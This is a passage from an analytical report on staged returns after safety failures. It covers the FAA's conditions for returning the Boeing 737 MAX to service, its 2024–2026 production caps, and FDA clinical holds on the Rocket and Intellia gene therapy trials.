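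Airlines also had to test the angle-of-attack sensors once on each aircraft. The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly without anyone noticing. In the test, mechanics use a fixture to hold the sensor's vane at a known angle and compare the reading with that angle. Several commenters wanted airlines to repeat the test regularly, but the FAA thought the checks before each flight and the automatic monitoring of the sensors were enough. It did add a periodic check of MCAS itself to the maintenance schedule, according to its alert to airlines, *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes*.

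Eight emergency checklists in the flight manual were new or revised. Pilots must now use the most relevant one, for a runaway stabiliser, when the stabiliser moves continuously without a command or moves in a way that does not suit the flight conditions. The second condition matters because MCAS had moved the stabiliser in bursts rather than continuously. Pilots must also memorise more of the steps, including controlling the nose with the column and the speed with the engines. Another checklist prohibits takeoff if a particular stabiliser warning light is on.

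### The readiness flight and the dispatch rules

After mechanics finished their work, a crew had to make an operational readiness flight before the aircraft could return to normal service. The FAA required only that the crew fly with the flaps up at 20,000 feet or higher. Air China and the United Arab Emirates' aviation authority thought this was too vague, but the FAA wanted airlines to be able to use their own procedures.

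The readiness flight mostly checked an aircraft that might have been parked for 20 months. It did not test MCAS, which acts only with the flaps up and at angles of attack that an aircraft should never reach in normal flight. The FAA had tested the new software separately during certification. The flight was quite a weak exit criterion because the airline had to repair any fault that appeared, but the directive did not require it to repeat the flight.

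The dispatch rules last much longer. Airlines can normally fly with certain equipment out of order if it appears on their FAA-approved minimum equipment list. Under the directive, an airline must adopt stricter terms before using its list to fly with faults in the flight control system. A MAX can no longer leave with the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, out of order. The warning sound for an autopilot disconnection must also work. The FAA had already revised its master list in April 2020, seven months before the return.

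The United Arab Emirates' aviation authority wanted the FAA to forbid flights with a broken heater on an angle-of-attack sensor, since pilots can't always avoid ice. The FAA still allows such flights if no icing is known or forecast, because it judged that the effects of an unheated sensor would not be hazardous. Some commenters pointed out that on the Ethiopian flight the heater had failed just as the sensor's reading jumped. The FAA replied that pilots get a warning when a heater fails and have a checklist for unreliable instruments.

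### Why pilots had to go back to the simulator

When the MAX entered service in 2017, pilots who already flew the 737 could move to it after a short computer course. The FAA did not require a simulator session. In April 2019, a month after the grounding, an FAA panel proposed in a draft report that computer training would be enough for the revised MCAS. Boeing changed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

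The month before, four crews from Southwest, American, United and Aeromexico had tried the new design in a simulator. Each crew faced at least four of seven possible failures, such as a sensor breaking off during takeoff, without being told what to do. Press accounts at the time linked Boeing's change of mind to these sessions, in which many of the pilots had not followed the correct procedures. Although the sample was small, the results cast doubt on the idea that pilots would find the right checklist without practice.

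The larger test took place at London's Gatwick Airport and ended on 22 September 2020. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union ran it together, with airline pilots of varied experience, including one with few flying hours. They tried the emergency checklists and the training that Boeing had proposed. The regulators concluded that airline pilots needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator, which moves and handles like the real aircraft.

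They also suggested changes to the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The FAA treated its final corrections as minor, but at least one could have mattered in flight. The draft told pilots what to do if the captain's "or" the first officer's altitude reading was unreliable, when it should have told them what to do if both were.

The FAA put the requirement in the report of its Flight Standardization Board, which decides what training each aircraft type needs. In the simulator, pilots must see MCAS act at a high angle of attack, fly by hand when their airspeed readings are unreliable, and move the stabiliser by turning the trim wheel. The training also covers a failed sensor and recovery from a stall. Airlines can't use a simulator for the trim wheel exercise if its wheel is less stiff than the real one. The board also added topics to the regular refresher training, and these also apply to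 the previous generation of 737s because many pilots fly both.

The FAA imposed this training through its power over airline training programmes, not through the directive. US airline pilots therefore had to complete it before flying the MAX, but the FAA could only recommend it as a minimum for foreign airlines.

The simulator requirement is in some tension with the FAA's conclusion that no failure of MCAS needs quick or unusual skill, which might suggest that a computer course is enough. But the new software can't remove every false alarm that follows a sensor failure, and crews still have to fly the aircraft during those alarms. Simulator practice therefore seems a sensible second defence, and it probably should have been required in 2017.

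### Approval by airline and by aircraft

*FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (AINonline, 2020) reported that the MAX could not return to service immediately after the FAA's decision. The agency first had to approve each US airline's revised training programme, and its inspectors had to audit each airline before its first readiness flight. Both steps were hold points, with the FAA as the release authority. The FAA's *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) told inspectors to check how mechanics had taken the aircraft out of storage, whether they had installed the software and tested the sensors, and whether the airline had updated its equipment list.

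The audit covered the airline's process. After an airline passed, it signed off on the work itself, and the directive did not require the FAA to approve each additional aircraft before it flew.

The FAA treated new aircraft more strictly. Boeing had built hundreds during the grounding but could not deliver them. The agency decided to inspect each one in person and issue the airworthiness certificates itself, a task it had often left to Boeing's employees. The FAA was still issuing them when a door plug blew out of a new MAX in January 2024.

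These approvals spread out the return, though nobody had planned it in stages. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* reports that American Airlines planned to resume some flights by late December 2020, and that United and Southwest planned to follow early in 2021. Use of the MAX grew as fast as airlines could modify aircraft and train pilots. Some members of the public had suggested limits, such as restricting flights over water or using the MAX only for cargo, but the FAA dismissed these as unrelated to the fault it was correcting.

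That fit the FAA's view of the problem. It had identified a specific fault and a repair for it, and a cargo flight with a faulty MCAS would still endanger its crew. But a period of limited flying could have revealed faults nobody had thought to look for, which was the purpose of the months at 48 and 75 percent power at Three Mile Island.

### How Europe, Canada and China differed

The FAA could lift its own ban, but each country decides whether aircraft registered there may fly. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) went to aviation authorities around the world and listed the modifications in the US directive. In its review, the FAA urged those authorities to adopt the directive and at least the same pilot training.

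Canada cleared the MAX on 18 January 2021 and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed on 27 January. Both required essentially the same software, wiring and tests, along with simulator training. They disagreed with the FAA mainly about the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. After a sensor failure, it can keep rattling for the rest of the flight, as it did on the Ethiopian aircraft. Canada and EASA let pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker.

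Several pilots' unions and Ethiopian Airlines had also asked the FAA to let pilots pull the breaker, but it refused. It said that some pilots can't easily reach the breakers from their seats, that pulling the wrong one might create another hazard, and that it did not want to lengthen an already long checklist. The regulators had seen the same data from Boeing, so the dispute was about whether the noise or the search for a breaker was the worse distraction. The Canadian and European view seems more persuasive, as long as the breaker is easy to identify, because a constant false stall warning makes every other task harder. But the FAA was right that the breakers were poorly placed for an emergency.

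EASA also banned the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings, in which the aircraft follows a narrow path, often around mountains. A crew that lost the autopilot there would have little room for error. The agency expected to lift the ban fairly soon. It also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, which Boeing agreed to develop, but EASA did not require it before the MAX returned to service.

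China was the first country to ground the MAX and one of the last to bring it back. The FAA's notification lists 13 Chinese airlines among the operators. China had helped to review the aircraft's original certification but did not take part in the joint evaluation at Gatwick. Its regulator had set three conditions for the aircraft's return: that it approve the design changes, that pilots receive full training, and that the causes of both crashes be clear. The regulator issued a directive in December 2021 that called for modifications much like the American ones, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The pandemic and trade disputes with the United States probably contributed to the delay, and it is hard to say how much of it was about safety.

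### What the families and pilots objected to

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its draft directive. Many commenters supported it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, saw progress on its recommendations about MCAS. The families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight disagreed with much of the approach and wanted Boeing to remove MCAS and the FAA to certify the MAX as a new type of aircraft.

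The families and the British Airline Pilots Association wanted MCAS to have at least three sensors, so that the computers could identify and ignore a faulty one and MCAS could keep working. With two, the software can tell that they disagree but not which is wrong. The FAA replied that MCAS does not need to keep working. The MAX needs it to meet the rules on how the controls feel near a stall, but pilots can fly and land safely without it, so it may shut down after a failure. Only a system that the aircraft can't fly without must keep working.

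This is a good answer to the specific danger that caused the crashes, but MCAS could still activate by mistake. If the computers detect a broken electrical circuit in one sensor, they ignore that sensor and MCAS relies on the other one until the aircraft lands, so a second failure could set it off. The FAA considered two such failures on one flight extremely improbable, and in its tests pilots could easily control the single movement that would follow.

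Pilots' unions were also worried about the trim wheel. One commenter said it took 15 turns to move the stabiliser by one degree, and on the Ethiopian flight the wheel had been very hard to turn at high speed. The FAA measured the strength of a range of men and women and flew tests with the stabiliser further out of position than the new software would allow. It found the forces needed to turn the wheel acceptable. Southwest's pilots' union thought the runaway stabiliser checklist had too many steps to remember and proposed combining some. The FAA said this would only put the same actions into fewer steps and make pilots more likely to miss one.

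The families also asked for the safety analysis behind the new design, including the diagrams showing how failures could combine. The FAA refused because the law protects Boeing's proprietary data, and it argued that its summary of nearly 100 pages gave the public enough information to comment. An independent board, with experts from NASA and the US Air Force, had reviewed the design, and the FAA said it had resolved every finding the board considered necessary for the return.

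The board is a safeguard, but outsiders could not check its work against the original analysis. Opponents could question witnesses in hearings at Three Mile Island, but for the MAX they could only send written comments, and the final directive differed from the draft in minor ways. The families had good reason to want to see Boeing's new analysis of MCAS, because the original had underestimated the danger.

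### What happened after the return

Boeing planned to have staff monitor every MAX flight around the clock, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020). The FAA had rejected a proposal that airlines report every stall warning and sensor disagreement on the MAX to Boeing and the regulators, because existing rules already required airlines to record faults and report emergencies. The FAA's directive set no threshold for grounding the fleet again, such as a number of false MCAS activations.

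In April 2021, less than five months after the FAA lifted the grounding, Boeing told 16 customers to check some of their aircraft for an electrical fault before flying them again. Airlines parked about 100 aircraft. A change in how Boeing fastened parts together had left a backup power control unit without a reliable electrical connection to the aircraft's metal frame, which could have affected the unit's operation. The FAA required repairs and approved Boeing's instructions for them in May.

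The fault was unrelated to MCAS, and Boeing found it on a newly built aircraft. Most of the parked aircraft seem to have been recent deliveries, which FAA inspectors had examined individually, so neither the inspections nor the flights before delivery had revealed the fault. The FAA had spent most of its 60,000 hours reviewing the design of the flight controls, which could not show whether the factory was building the aircraft properly.

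From its return to service to the end of 2024, the MAX had no fatal accidents, though airlines flew it on far more flights than before the grounding. This is good evidence that the MCAS redesign worked, since the old design had failed twice within five months.

The argument over the third sensor and the stick shaker continued after the MAX returned to service. In December 2022 the US Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data to the MAX and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Airlines will have to fit both to aircraft they already fly, by a deadline set from the date the FAA certifies the largest version, the MAX 10.

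## How the FAA capped and then raised 737 production after the 2024 door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about three miles above Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The pilots landed safely and everyone on board survived. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

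The FAA's 2020 directive had corrected a fault in the MAX's design. In 2024 the design was sound, but Boeing had failed to follow it in the factory, so fixing the grounded aircraft would not stop Boeing from building more with the same fault. The FAA therefore set a condition for each grounded aircraft to return to service and separately limited how many new ones Boeing could build.

### The inspection that released each aircraft

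The FAA grounded about 171 Boeing 737-9s on 6 January, including 144 on the US register. Under its emergency directive, no aircraft with a door plug could fly until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary corrections, using a method that a named FAA manager had approved. Airlines could move a grounded aircraft only with a special permit and with the cabin unpressurised. The FAA estimated that each inspection would take up to eight hours.

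According to a Flightradar24 timeline, Alaska Airlines said on the day of the grounding that it had cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft because mechanics had recently checked their door plugs during heavy maintenance. Under the directive, those checks counted only if they followed an approved method, and no method had been approved yet.

The FAA approved a method of complying with its airworthiness directive on 8 January. Its letter, *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*, refers to instructions that Boeing had sent the same day, so the review was apparently very short. By 9 January, Boeing was rewriting the instructions because of feedback, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024).

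The FAA was more careful with the new version of the instructions. It praised them as exhaustive in *For the Safety of American Travelers* (2024) but refused to approve them until it had seen the results of inspections on 40 aircraft. Airlines finished those inspections by 17 January. A board of safety experts then reviewed the process, and on 24 January the FAA (2024) approved it for every grounded aircraft. Mechanics had to inspect specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both door plugs and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners to the correct torque and repair any damage.

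The 40 inspections tested the instructions on almost a quarter of the fleet. If the instructions had missed a loose bolt, airlines would have returned all 171 aircraft to service with the same gap in their checks. The test put nobody in danger because the aircraft stayed on the ground. Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024) reported that Alaska and United found loose bolts on a number of other aircraft.

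An aircraft could fly without further limits once an inspection showed that its door plugs matched the original design. Alaska planned to fly its first few aircraft on 26 January, and United hoped to follow on 28 January, about three weeks after the accident.

### A cap above what Boeing was building

When it approved the inspection, the FAA also told Boeing that it would not allow any increase in MAX production or approve new production lines until it was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality problems. The announcement did not give a number, but the limit was 38 aircraft a month. Boeing was building about 30 a month at the time, according to Fortune (2024), and had wanted to build more for some time.

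The cap of 38 a month did not force Boeing to slow down. Output fell well below that rate in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), and a strike interrupted it late in the year. Boeing did not reach the cap until May 2025 (Runway Girl Network, 2025), so for 16 months the FAA was mainly preventing it from planning for a faster rate.

One purpose of the cap was to make Boeing put quality ahead of speed. *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, made public a May 2024 Boeing survey of about 2,100 manufacturing employees. Only 47 percent responded favourably to the statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards. The staff inferred that the pressure may have been much worse in 2018, when Boeing was building up to 52 737s a month. The survey also suggests that a cap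 does little to relieve pressure on workers when output is below it and managers are still trying to reach it.

### The audit and the six measures

The FAA sent about 35 people to audit Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and the Wichita factory of Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselages. Boeing got about 48 hours' notice instead of the usual one or two weeks, and the audit lasted six weeks. According to the Senate memo, the auditors alleged 97 violations at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. In 23 examples, employees had not followed procedures or lacked the skill for the job.

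In February 2024 the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing its quality problems. Boeing delivered it in May, with six measures of how well its factories were working. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* defines them:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent redoing work because of faulty parts from suppliers or Boeing's own parts factories
- parts shortages per day
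- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs on each aircraft when it leaves final assembly, which Boeing calls travelled work
- quality faults per aircraft that earlier checks missed, counted before delivery

Boeing collected the figures, and the FAA used them to decide whether a higher rate was justified. Senior FAA officials met with Boeing every week and reviewed its progress every month. According to Airways, Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's Administrator, said there was "no goal, no timeline" and that the agency could watch the measures in real time.

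AirInsight describes a more definite rule, in which the measures had to stay in a "green zone" for a required number of months before Boeing could build faster. That would be an exit criterion with a dwell time. Publicly, Boeing says only that each measure has defined criteria that trigger corrective action.

Boeing also created hold points inside the factory. A 737 passes through ten stations on the production line, and mechanics must now finish a set of critical jobs at each one before the aircraft moves on. The third station has six such jobs, including fitting four key flight deck panels, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing’s New Traveled Work Process Is Key To Its Rate Ramp-Up Plans*. Boeing itself decides when to release an aircraft, and it can move an unfinished one after a risk assessment or with approval from senior staff. The company says the number of "travelled" jobs, those left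 to be finished at a later station, has halved on each 737 since March 2024.

### From 38 to 47 a month

In July 2025, two months after reaching the limit, Boeing had still not asked the FAA to raise it. Bryan Bedford, who had replaced Whitaker, wanted to assess the company's suppliers before raising the cap, according to Profit's *US aviation regulators to assess Boeing’s supply chain* (2025). On 17 October the FAA raised the cap to 42 a month, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. The agency said the increase would not change how it oversaw Boeing, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported.

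The next increase, to 47 aircraft a month, came in May 2026 after what Boeing called a capstone review with the FAA. Before the final review began, Boeing had tested its system at that rate, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Presumably it ran parts of the line that fast without finishing more than 42 aircraft in a month. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said the company will raise the monthly rate by five aircraft at a time, with about six months between increases. That interval is a kind of dwell time, but it comes from Boeing's plans, and the FAA does not seem to have published a minimum.

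The FAA allowed a higher production rate than Boeing's factory could reliably reach. In September 2026 Ortberg said output was taking longer than expected to settle at 47 a month because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. A staged return can show a regulator such a problem before the next step, if the regulator waits for the operator to reach the current one.

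Boeing plans to raise 737 production to 52 a month with a new line in Everett, Washington, according to a company article by Crowe (2026), *Boeing leaders discuss production gains and rate plans ahead of air shows*. The FAA had refused to approve new lines or higher rates since January 2024. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, reported on 23 November that the agency had added the 737 to the production certificate for Everett. Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line or speed up production. Ortberg has said that the company can't build 57 a month at Renton with its current safety and quality processes, so it is at least treating those processes as a limit on speed.

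### Who signs for each new aircraft

Meanwhile, the FAA was deciding whether Boeing's employees could again issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf. The agency had taken back that authority in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787, a larger jet that also had production faults.

On 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with the agency. Over eight months, Boeing and the FAA found similar production quality, and the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates for both types from 20 July 2026.

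The FAA restored its trust in Boeing in stages, a process that had little to do with whether the grounded 737-9s were safe. Those aircraft returned to service in early 2024, after mechanics showed that their door plugs matched the design. An inspector can check that in a day, but a company that does good work one month may slip the next, so the FAA looked at Boeing's conduct over many months. It decided separately on production rates and on Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. Boeing regained part of that authority three weeks before its first rate increase and the rest two months after its second.

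Alternating the weeks was a clever way to test whether Boeing's staff were more lenient than the FAA's. If they were, the FAA should have found more faults in its own weeks. Both groups were checking the same products from the same factories over the same months, which rules out many other explanations for a difference. Few exit criteria in this field compare the operator with its regulator so directly.

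The test had weaknesses. Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare results, so they may have been more careful than usual. The NRC had the same worry about the staff at Three Mile Island. Similar findings from the two groups don't show that either finds every fault. The FAA was already issuing every MAX certificate when the Alaska aircraft left the factory without its bolts, so its own final check had missed the fault.

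The door-plug failure supports the FAA's main practical reason for giving Boeing back the job of checking finished aircraft. An inspector who checks finished aircraft has less time to watch mechanics build them, and missing bolts are much easier to see before the cabin walls go in. The agency said that under the new arrangement, more of its inspectors would observe critical stages of assembly and check that mechanics were following the approved design.

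A letter to the FAA from Senator Grassley cites a congressional investigation into the MAX crashes, which found that the agency's delegation to Boeing created "inherent conflicts of interest". Some Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information about the MAX. Boeing says it has since given these employees an independent reporting structure and that more of them now report in surveys that they can work without interference, but it does not give the percentages. The alternating weeks could not test very well whether employees were free from interference, because those under pressure to hide a problem might behave differently when the FAA is checking similar aircraft a week later.

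### How much outsiders could check

Boeing has published the names of its six measures, but not the thresholds or its monthly results. Scott Hamilton, an aviation analyst, complained that Boeing's press releases about its progress had little data to support them. The FAA had said that Boeing would publish more "in the interest of transparency and public confidence", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FAA will not allow Boeing to boost 737 MAX production yet*, but American Machinist noted in 2024 that the company had not released specific details of its improvement programme. The figures Boeing does publish are hard to interpret. For instance, it says that defects in 737 fuselage assembly have fallen by an average of 40 percent from 2025, but not how many there were.

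The FAA said it could not release more details of its audit because the audit was part of an open investigation. The six measures were meant to show the agency where to look, and it never relied on them alone. In its *Press Conference on Boeing's Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, the FAA promised more inspectors in the factories, extra inspections at critical points and more conversations with employees. It was also still certifying every MAX itself.

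This is a reasonable use for the six measures, because they would be a poor guide on their own. Four of them count rework, shortages or unfinished jobs, which can show that a factory is under strain. The last one counts faults found before delivery, so it would not have included the missing bolts on the Alaska aircraft, which nobody noticed.

If the FAA's own judgement was the real safeguard, outsiders needed a reason to trust it. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* concluded that those processes were "not effective". The DOT is the FAA's parent department. The FAA may have improved a good deal in the year between that report and the first increase in the cap. Keeping audit findings private during an investigation is understandable, but that doesn't justify withholding the thresholds. If the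 FAA had published them, along with the number of months Boeing had to meet them, anyone could have checked whether Boeing had earned the increase to 42 aircraft a month.

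## How clinical trials resume with lower doses and fewer patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drug trials, publishes even less about its conditions for resuming trials than the aviation regulator did about its conditions for Boeing. If the FDA finds that a trial exposes people to unreasonable risk, it can impose a clinical hold, an order that stops all or part of the trial. Under its regulations, it must explain the order in writing within 30 days to the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply, and the halted part of the trial can't resume until the agency agrees.

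The regulations also generally stop the FDA from revealing that a trial application exists unless the sponsor has already made it public. In 2025 the agency began publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs for sale, but it does not routinely publish hold letters. The conditions described below are therefore known only from what the companies announced or told analysts and reporters. Even a trial's funders may depend on the company for information. After a patient died in a 2025 Rocket Pharmaceuticals trial, *Statement from CIRM's President* (Thomas, 2025) repeated the account Rocket had given CIRM, a California state agency that was paying part of the trial's cost, and sent readers to Rocket's website for more.

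### The death in Rocket's trial

Danon disease is a rare inherited disorder that weakens the heart. Male patients often die in adolescence or early adulthood, and the only definitive treatment is a heart transplant. Rocket's gene therapy, RP-A501, is a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a working copy of the faulty gene into heart cells.

Rocket planned to treat 12 patients in a trial meant to support approval, and had treated six by May 2025. One developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid leaks from the smallest blood vessels and blood pressure can fall enough to damage organs. He also had an acute infection and died. A second patient had similar symptoms but recovered, Clinical Trials Arena reported.

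When Rocket learned of the complication, it stopped dosing and told the FDA, which imposed a hold on 23 May. According to Fierce Biotech's *Rocket launches from FDA hold*, the FDA acted before the patient died, but CGTLive's *FDA Lifts Clinical Hold on Rocket's Trial for Danon Disease Gene Therapy* (2025) puts the hold after the death. The FDA lifted the hold in August, less than three months later.

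The FDA had put an earlier trial of the same therapy on hold for about three months in 2021 while Rocket rewrote its guidelines for choosing patients and managing side effects. Rocket said at the time that no drug-related side effect in the adult patients had prompted the hold, according to FDAnews' *FDA Lifts Hold on Rocket Pharma's Danon Disease Therapy*.

### Why Rocket changed the drugs and the dose

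The infusion contains so much virus that it can activate complement, blood proteins that attack microbes. Complement can also injure small blood vessels and cause clots in them, a condition called thrombotic microangiopathy (TMA). Rocket had seen complement activation in some patients, so it added a pre-infusion drug that blocks C3, one of the main complement proteins. It later named this drug as a possible cause of the capillary leak.

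The restart protocol dropped the C3 inhibitor. Patients still receive rituximab, sirolimus and steroids to dampen the immune system, much as the children in Rocket's first trial did, but without the C3 inhibitor they lose some protection against TMA. Doctors now give eculizumab more readily when tests suggest that complement is about to activate. Eculizumab blocks a different complement protein, C5. Analysts at the investment bank William Blair welcomed the removal of the C3 inhibitor but questioned whether eculizumab would be enough to prevent TMA, Fierce Biotech reported.

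Rocket also cut the dose by 43 percent, from 6.7 × 10¹³ to 3.8 × 10¹³ genome copies per kilogram of body weight. For a patient weighing 60 kilograms, the total dose falls from about 4 quadrillion copies of the gene to 2.3 quadrillion. The obvious safety reason for the cut is that a smaller dose gives the immune system less virus to react to.

Rocket has put more weight on a change in the product. Rocket Pharmaceuticals (2026) chose the new dose after analysing the commercial-grade version used in this trial. A larger share of its virus shells are full, meaning they contain the gene, so the company expects the smaller dose to work as well as the doses that helped patients in the first trial. But the dose is already measured in copies of the gene, not shells, so fuller shells don't obviously explain why a smaller dose would work as well. Presumably some of the copies in the older product were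 incomplete, so the count overstated how much useful material patients received.

The evidence that the lower dose works is still limited. In a mouse model of the disease, it produced about as much of the missing protein in the heart as a higher dose did, but William Blair's analysts doubted that it would give adults a lasting benefit. An operator can run a reactor at 48 percent power for a month and then raise it, but a patient who gets too little gene therapy usually can't have a second infusion, because the first one leaves antibodies against the virus. A lower dose therefore reduces the risk of side effects but increases the risk of an inadequate treatment that usually can't be repeated.

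Because Rocket changed the drugs and the dose together, it won't be clear which change helped if the next patients stay healthy. This matters little for deciding whether the trial may continue, but it matters more to other companies that use the same kind of virus and want to know whether the C3 inhibitor caused the harm.

### What a four-week gap can catch

Under the terms of the restart, Rocket could at first treat only three patients, one at a time, with at least four weeks between infusions. This sequential dosing, with a dwell time between patients, lets doctors stop before the next patient receives the same dose if one has a severe reaction. The safeguard matters more for a one-time gene therapy than for a pill because doctors cannot remove the virus after infusing it.

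The four-week gap between patients should be long enough for the two complications Rocket most feared, TMA and capillary leak, to appear. Both usually develop within days or a couple of weeks of a large dose of this kind of virus. With a one-week gap, Rocket might have treated the next patient just as the previous one was becoming ill.

The gap would be less reliable for catching slower reactions. In a trial by another company, Intellia Therapeutics, a patient received a gene-editing drug on 30 September 2025, and Intellia reported the patient's life-threatening liver reaction 27 days later, on 27 October. That drug works differently from Rocket's, but a four-week gap would only just have caught the reaction, and the patient died after the four weeks had passed. The gap also cannot show whether a treatment keeps working or causes harm years later, and three patients are far too few to reveal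 an uncommon reaction.

### Nine more patients

Rocket had treated its three patients by about the middle of 2026, and none had TMA or capillary leak. It then had to return to the FDA before deciding how to finish the trial, a plan the investment bank Evercore ISI had described in 2025. In September the FDA reviewed the results, including at least four weeks of follow-up on each patient, and agreed that Rocket could continue at the new dose.

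This was in effect a hold point that the FDA had the authority to release. But neither the FDA nor Rocket had said publicly what result would be good enough to release it. If one patient had developed mild TMA that eculizumab cured, outsiders could not have predicted whether the trial would continue.

The waiting periods accounted for little of the delay. Two four-week gaps and four weeks of follow-up on the last patient total 12 weeks, but about 13 months passed between the end of the hold and the FDA's agreement. Rocket told Evercore at the start that it did not expect dosing to resume until 2026.

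The FDA wants 12 male patients treated at the new, lower dose with the commercial-grade product. The three treated in the restart count towards that number, but the six treated before the hold don't, so the trial will need 18 patients instead of the original 12. Rocket expects to treat the remaining nine by the middle of 2027. It has not said whether they must also be treated four weeks apart, and the schedule is consistent with either, since nine infusions four weeks apart would take about seven and a half months.

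Rocket Pharmaceuticals described the safety results in October 2026 as preliminary. The trial will succeed if, after a year, at least seven of the 12 patients each have the missing protein in their heart muscle and a reduction of at least 10 percent in the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber, adjusted for body size. The first results are due in mid-2028. The FDA has let Rocket treat nine more people based on evidence about early side effects, long before anyone knows whether the reduced dose works. That seems acceptable for a disease this severe, and waiting a year after each patient would make the trial impossible to finish.

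### Two Intellia trials and one death

Intellia's drug nexiguran ziclumeran (nex-z) uses the DNA-cutting tool CRISPR to switch off the gene in the liver that makes transthyretin, a protein that can misfold and build up in the body. Intellia was running two late-stage trials, each comparing a single 55-milligram infusion with a placebo. MAGNITUDE was to enrol about 1,200 people with heart damage caused by the protein, and MAGNITUDE-2 about 50 people with an inherited form of the disease that damages the nerves.

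In October 2025 a MAGNITUDE patient had a Grade 4, or life-threatening, rise in transaminases, enzymes that leak out of injured liver cells. The patient's bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears, also rose. Together, these rises suggest that an inflamed liver is starting to fail. They met the criteria for a pause in Intellia's trial plan, so the company stopped dosing in both trials. The FDA placed both on hold on 29 October.

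The patient died on 5 November. Intellia thought its drug had probably caused the liver injury but not the death. According to Clinical Trials Arena (2026), Intellia's chief executive, John Leonard, later attributed the death to sepsis, after surgeons found an ulcer and a perforation in the patient's abdomen. BioSpace's *Intellia finds genetic suspect for liver safety signals with ATTR gene therapy* (2026) instead attributes the death to liver complications.

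BioSpace's *Intellia's CRISPR Gene Therapy Free To Move Forward* (2026) notes that Intellia had already reported a significant rise in liver enzymes in one patient in 2022 and a life-threatening case in May 2025. Intellia Therapeutics (2025) reported Grade 4 rises in less than 1 percent of everyone enrolled in MAGNITUDE. But a third of them were due to receive the placebo, so the rate among people who got the drug could have been up to about 1.5 percent.

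### Why the smaller trial went first

The FDA lifted its hold on MAGNITUDE-2 on 27 January 2026 and on MAGNITUDE on 2 March. It has not publicly explained the order, but differences between the trials probably influenced it. No MAGNITUDE-2 patient had experienced a Grade 4 rise. MAGNITUDE's patients are typically older and at higher risk, and Fierce Biotech's *After patient death, FDA lifts hold on 1 of 2 late-stage trials* suggested that these factors and the trial's size had led to closer scrutiny.

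Resuming MAGNITUDE-2 first would expose far fewer new patients to the drug than resuming MAGNITUDE. MAGNITUDE-2 had enrolled 47 people when the hold began, and Intellia Therapeutics (2026) raised the trial's target to about 60 as part of the restart. Half of the 13 or so new patients would get the placebo, so only six or seven more people would receive the drug in the near term. MAGNITUDE still needed up to 550 people, about 365 of whom would receive the drug.

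The FDA released the small trial, MAGNITUDE-2, before the large one, MAGNITUDE, but it almost certainly had no results from newly treated patients when it made the second release. Intellia still needed to bring in ethics committees, investigators and regulators in other countries. Intellia Therapeutics (2026) said on 11 May, ten weeks after the FDA released MAGNITUDE, that screening had only recently resumed in both trials. If the FDA had wanted MAGNITUDE-2 to serve as a test, it would have had to wait until a set number of patients had been treated in that trial before releasing MAGNITUDE.

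### Liver tests, steroids and weak hearts

Intellia resumed both trials by changing whom it treats and how closely doctors monitor them, without lowering the dose or treating patients one at a time. The central measure was more frequent liver tests, which the company had already ordered at every site by 6 November 2025, before the FDA sent its formal hold letter. The extra tests do not prevent liver injury, but they give doctors more time to act.

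The terms that Intellia Therapeutics (2026) announced in March add guidance for patients whose transaminases rise in the first period after dosing. Doctors can give them a short course of steroids, though the company has not published the level at which treatment should begin. Such a rise can lead to treatment for that patient but does not stop the trial.

Both trials now exclude people with certain liver abnormalities. MAGNITUDE also excludes people with recently unstable heart disease or an ejection fraction below 25 percent, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out less than a quarter of its blood with each beat, compared with more than half in a healthy heart.

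After a liver injury, Intellia excluded people with weak hearts from its nex-z trial. Nothing suggests that a weak heart makes the liver reaction more likely, but someone with a failing heart is less able to survive any severe illness. The rule should therefore make a reaction less deadly, but not less common. Intellia may also need longer to find out whether nex-z helps, because the trial counts deaths and other cardiovascular events, and the people most likely to have them are now excluded. The results will also be less informative about the sickest patients.

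### A cause found after the restart

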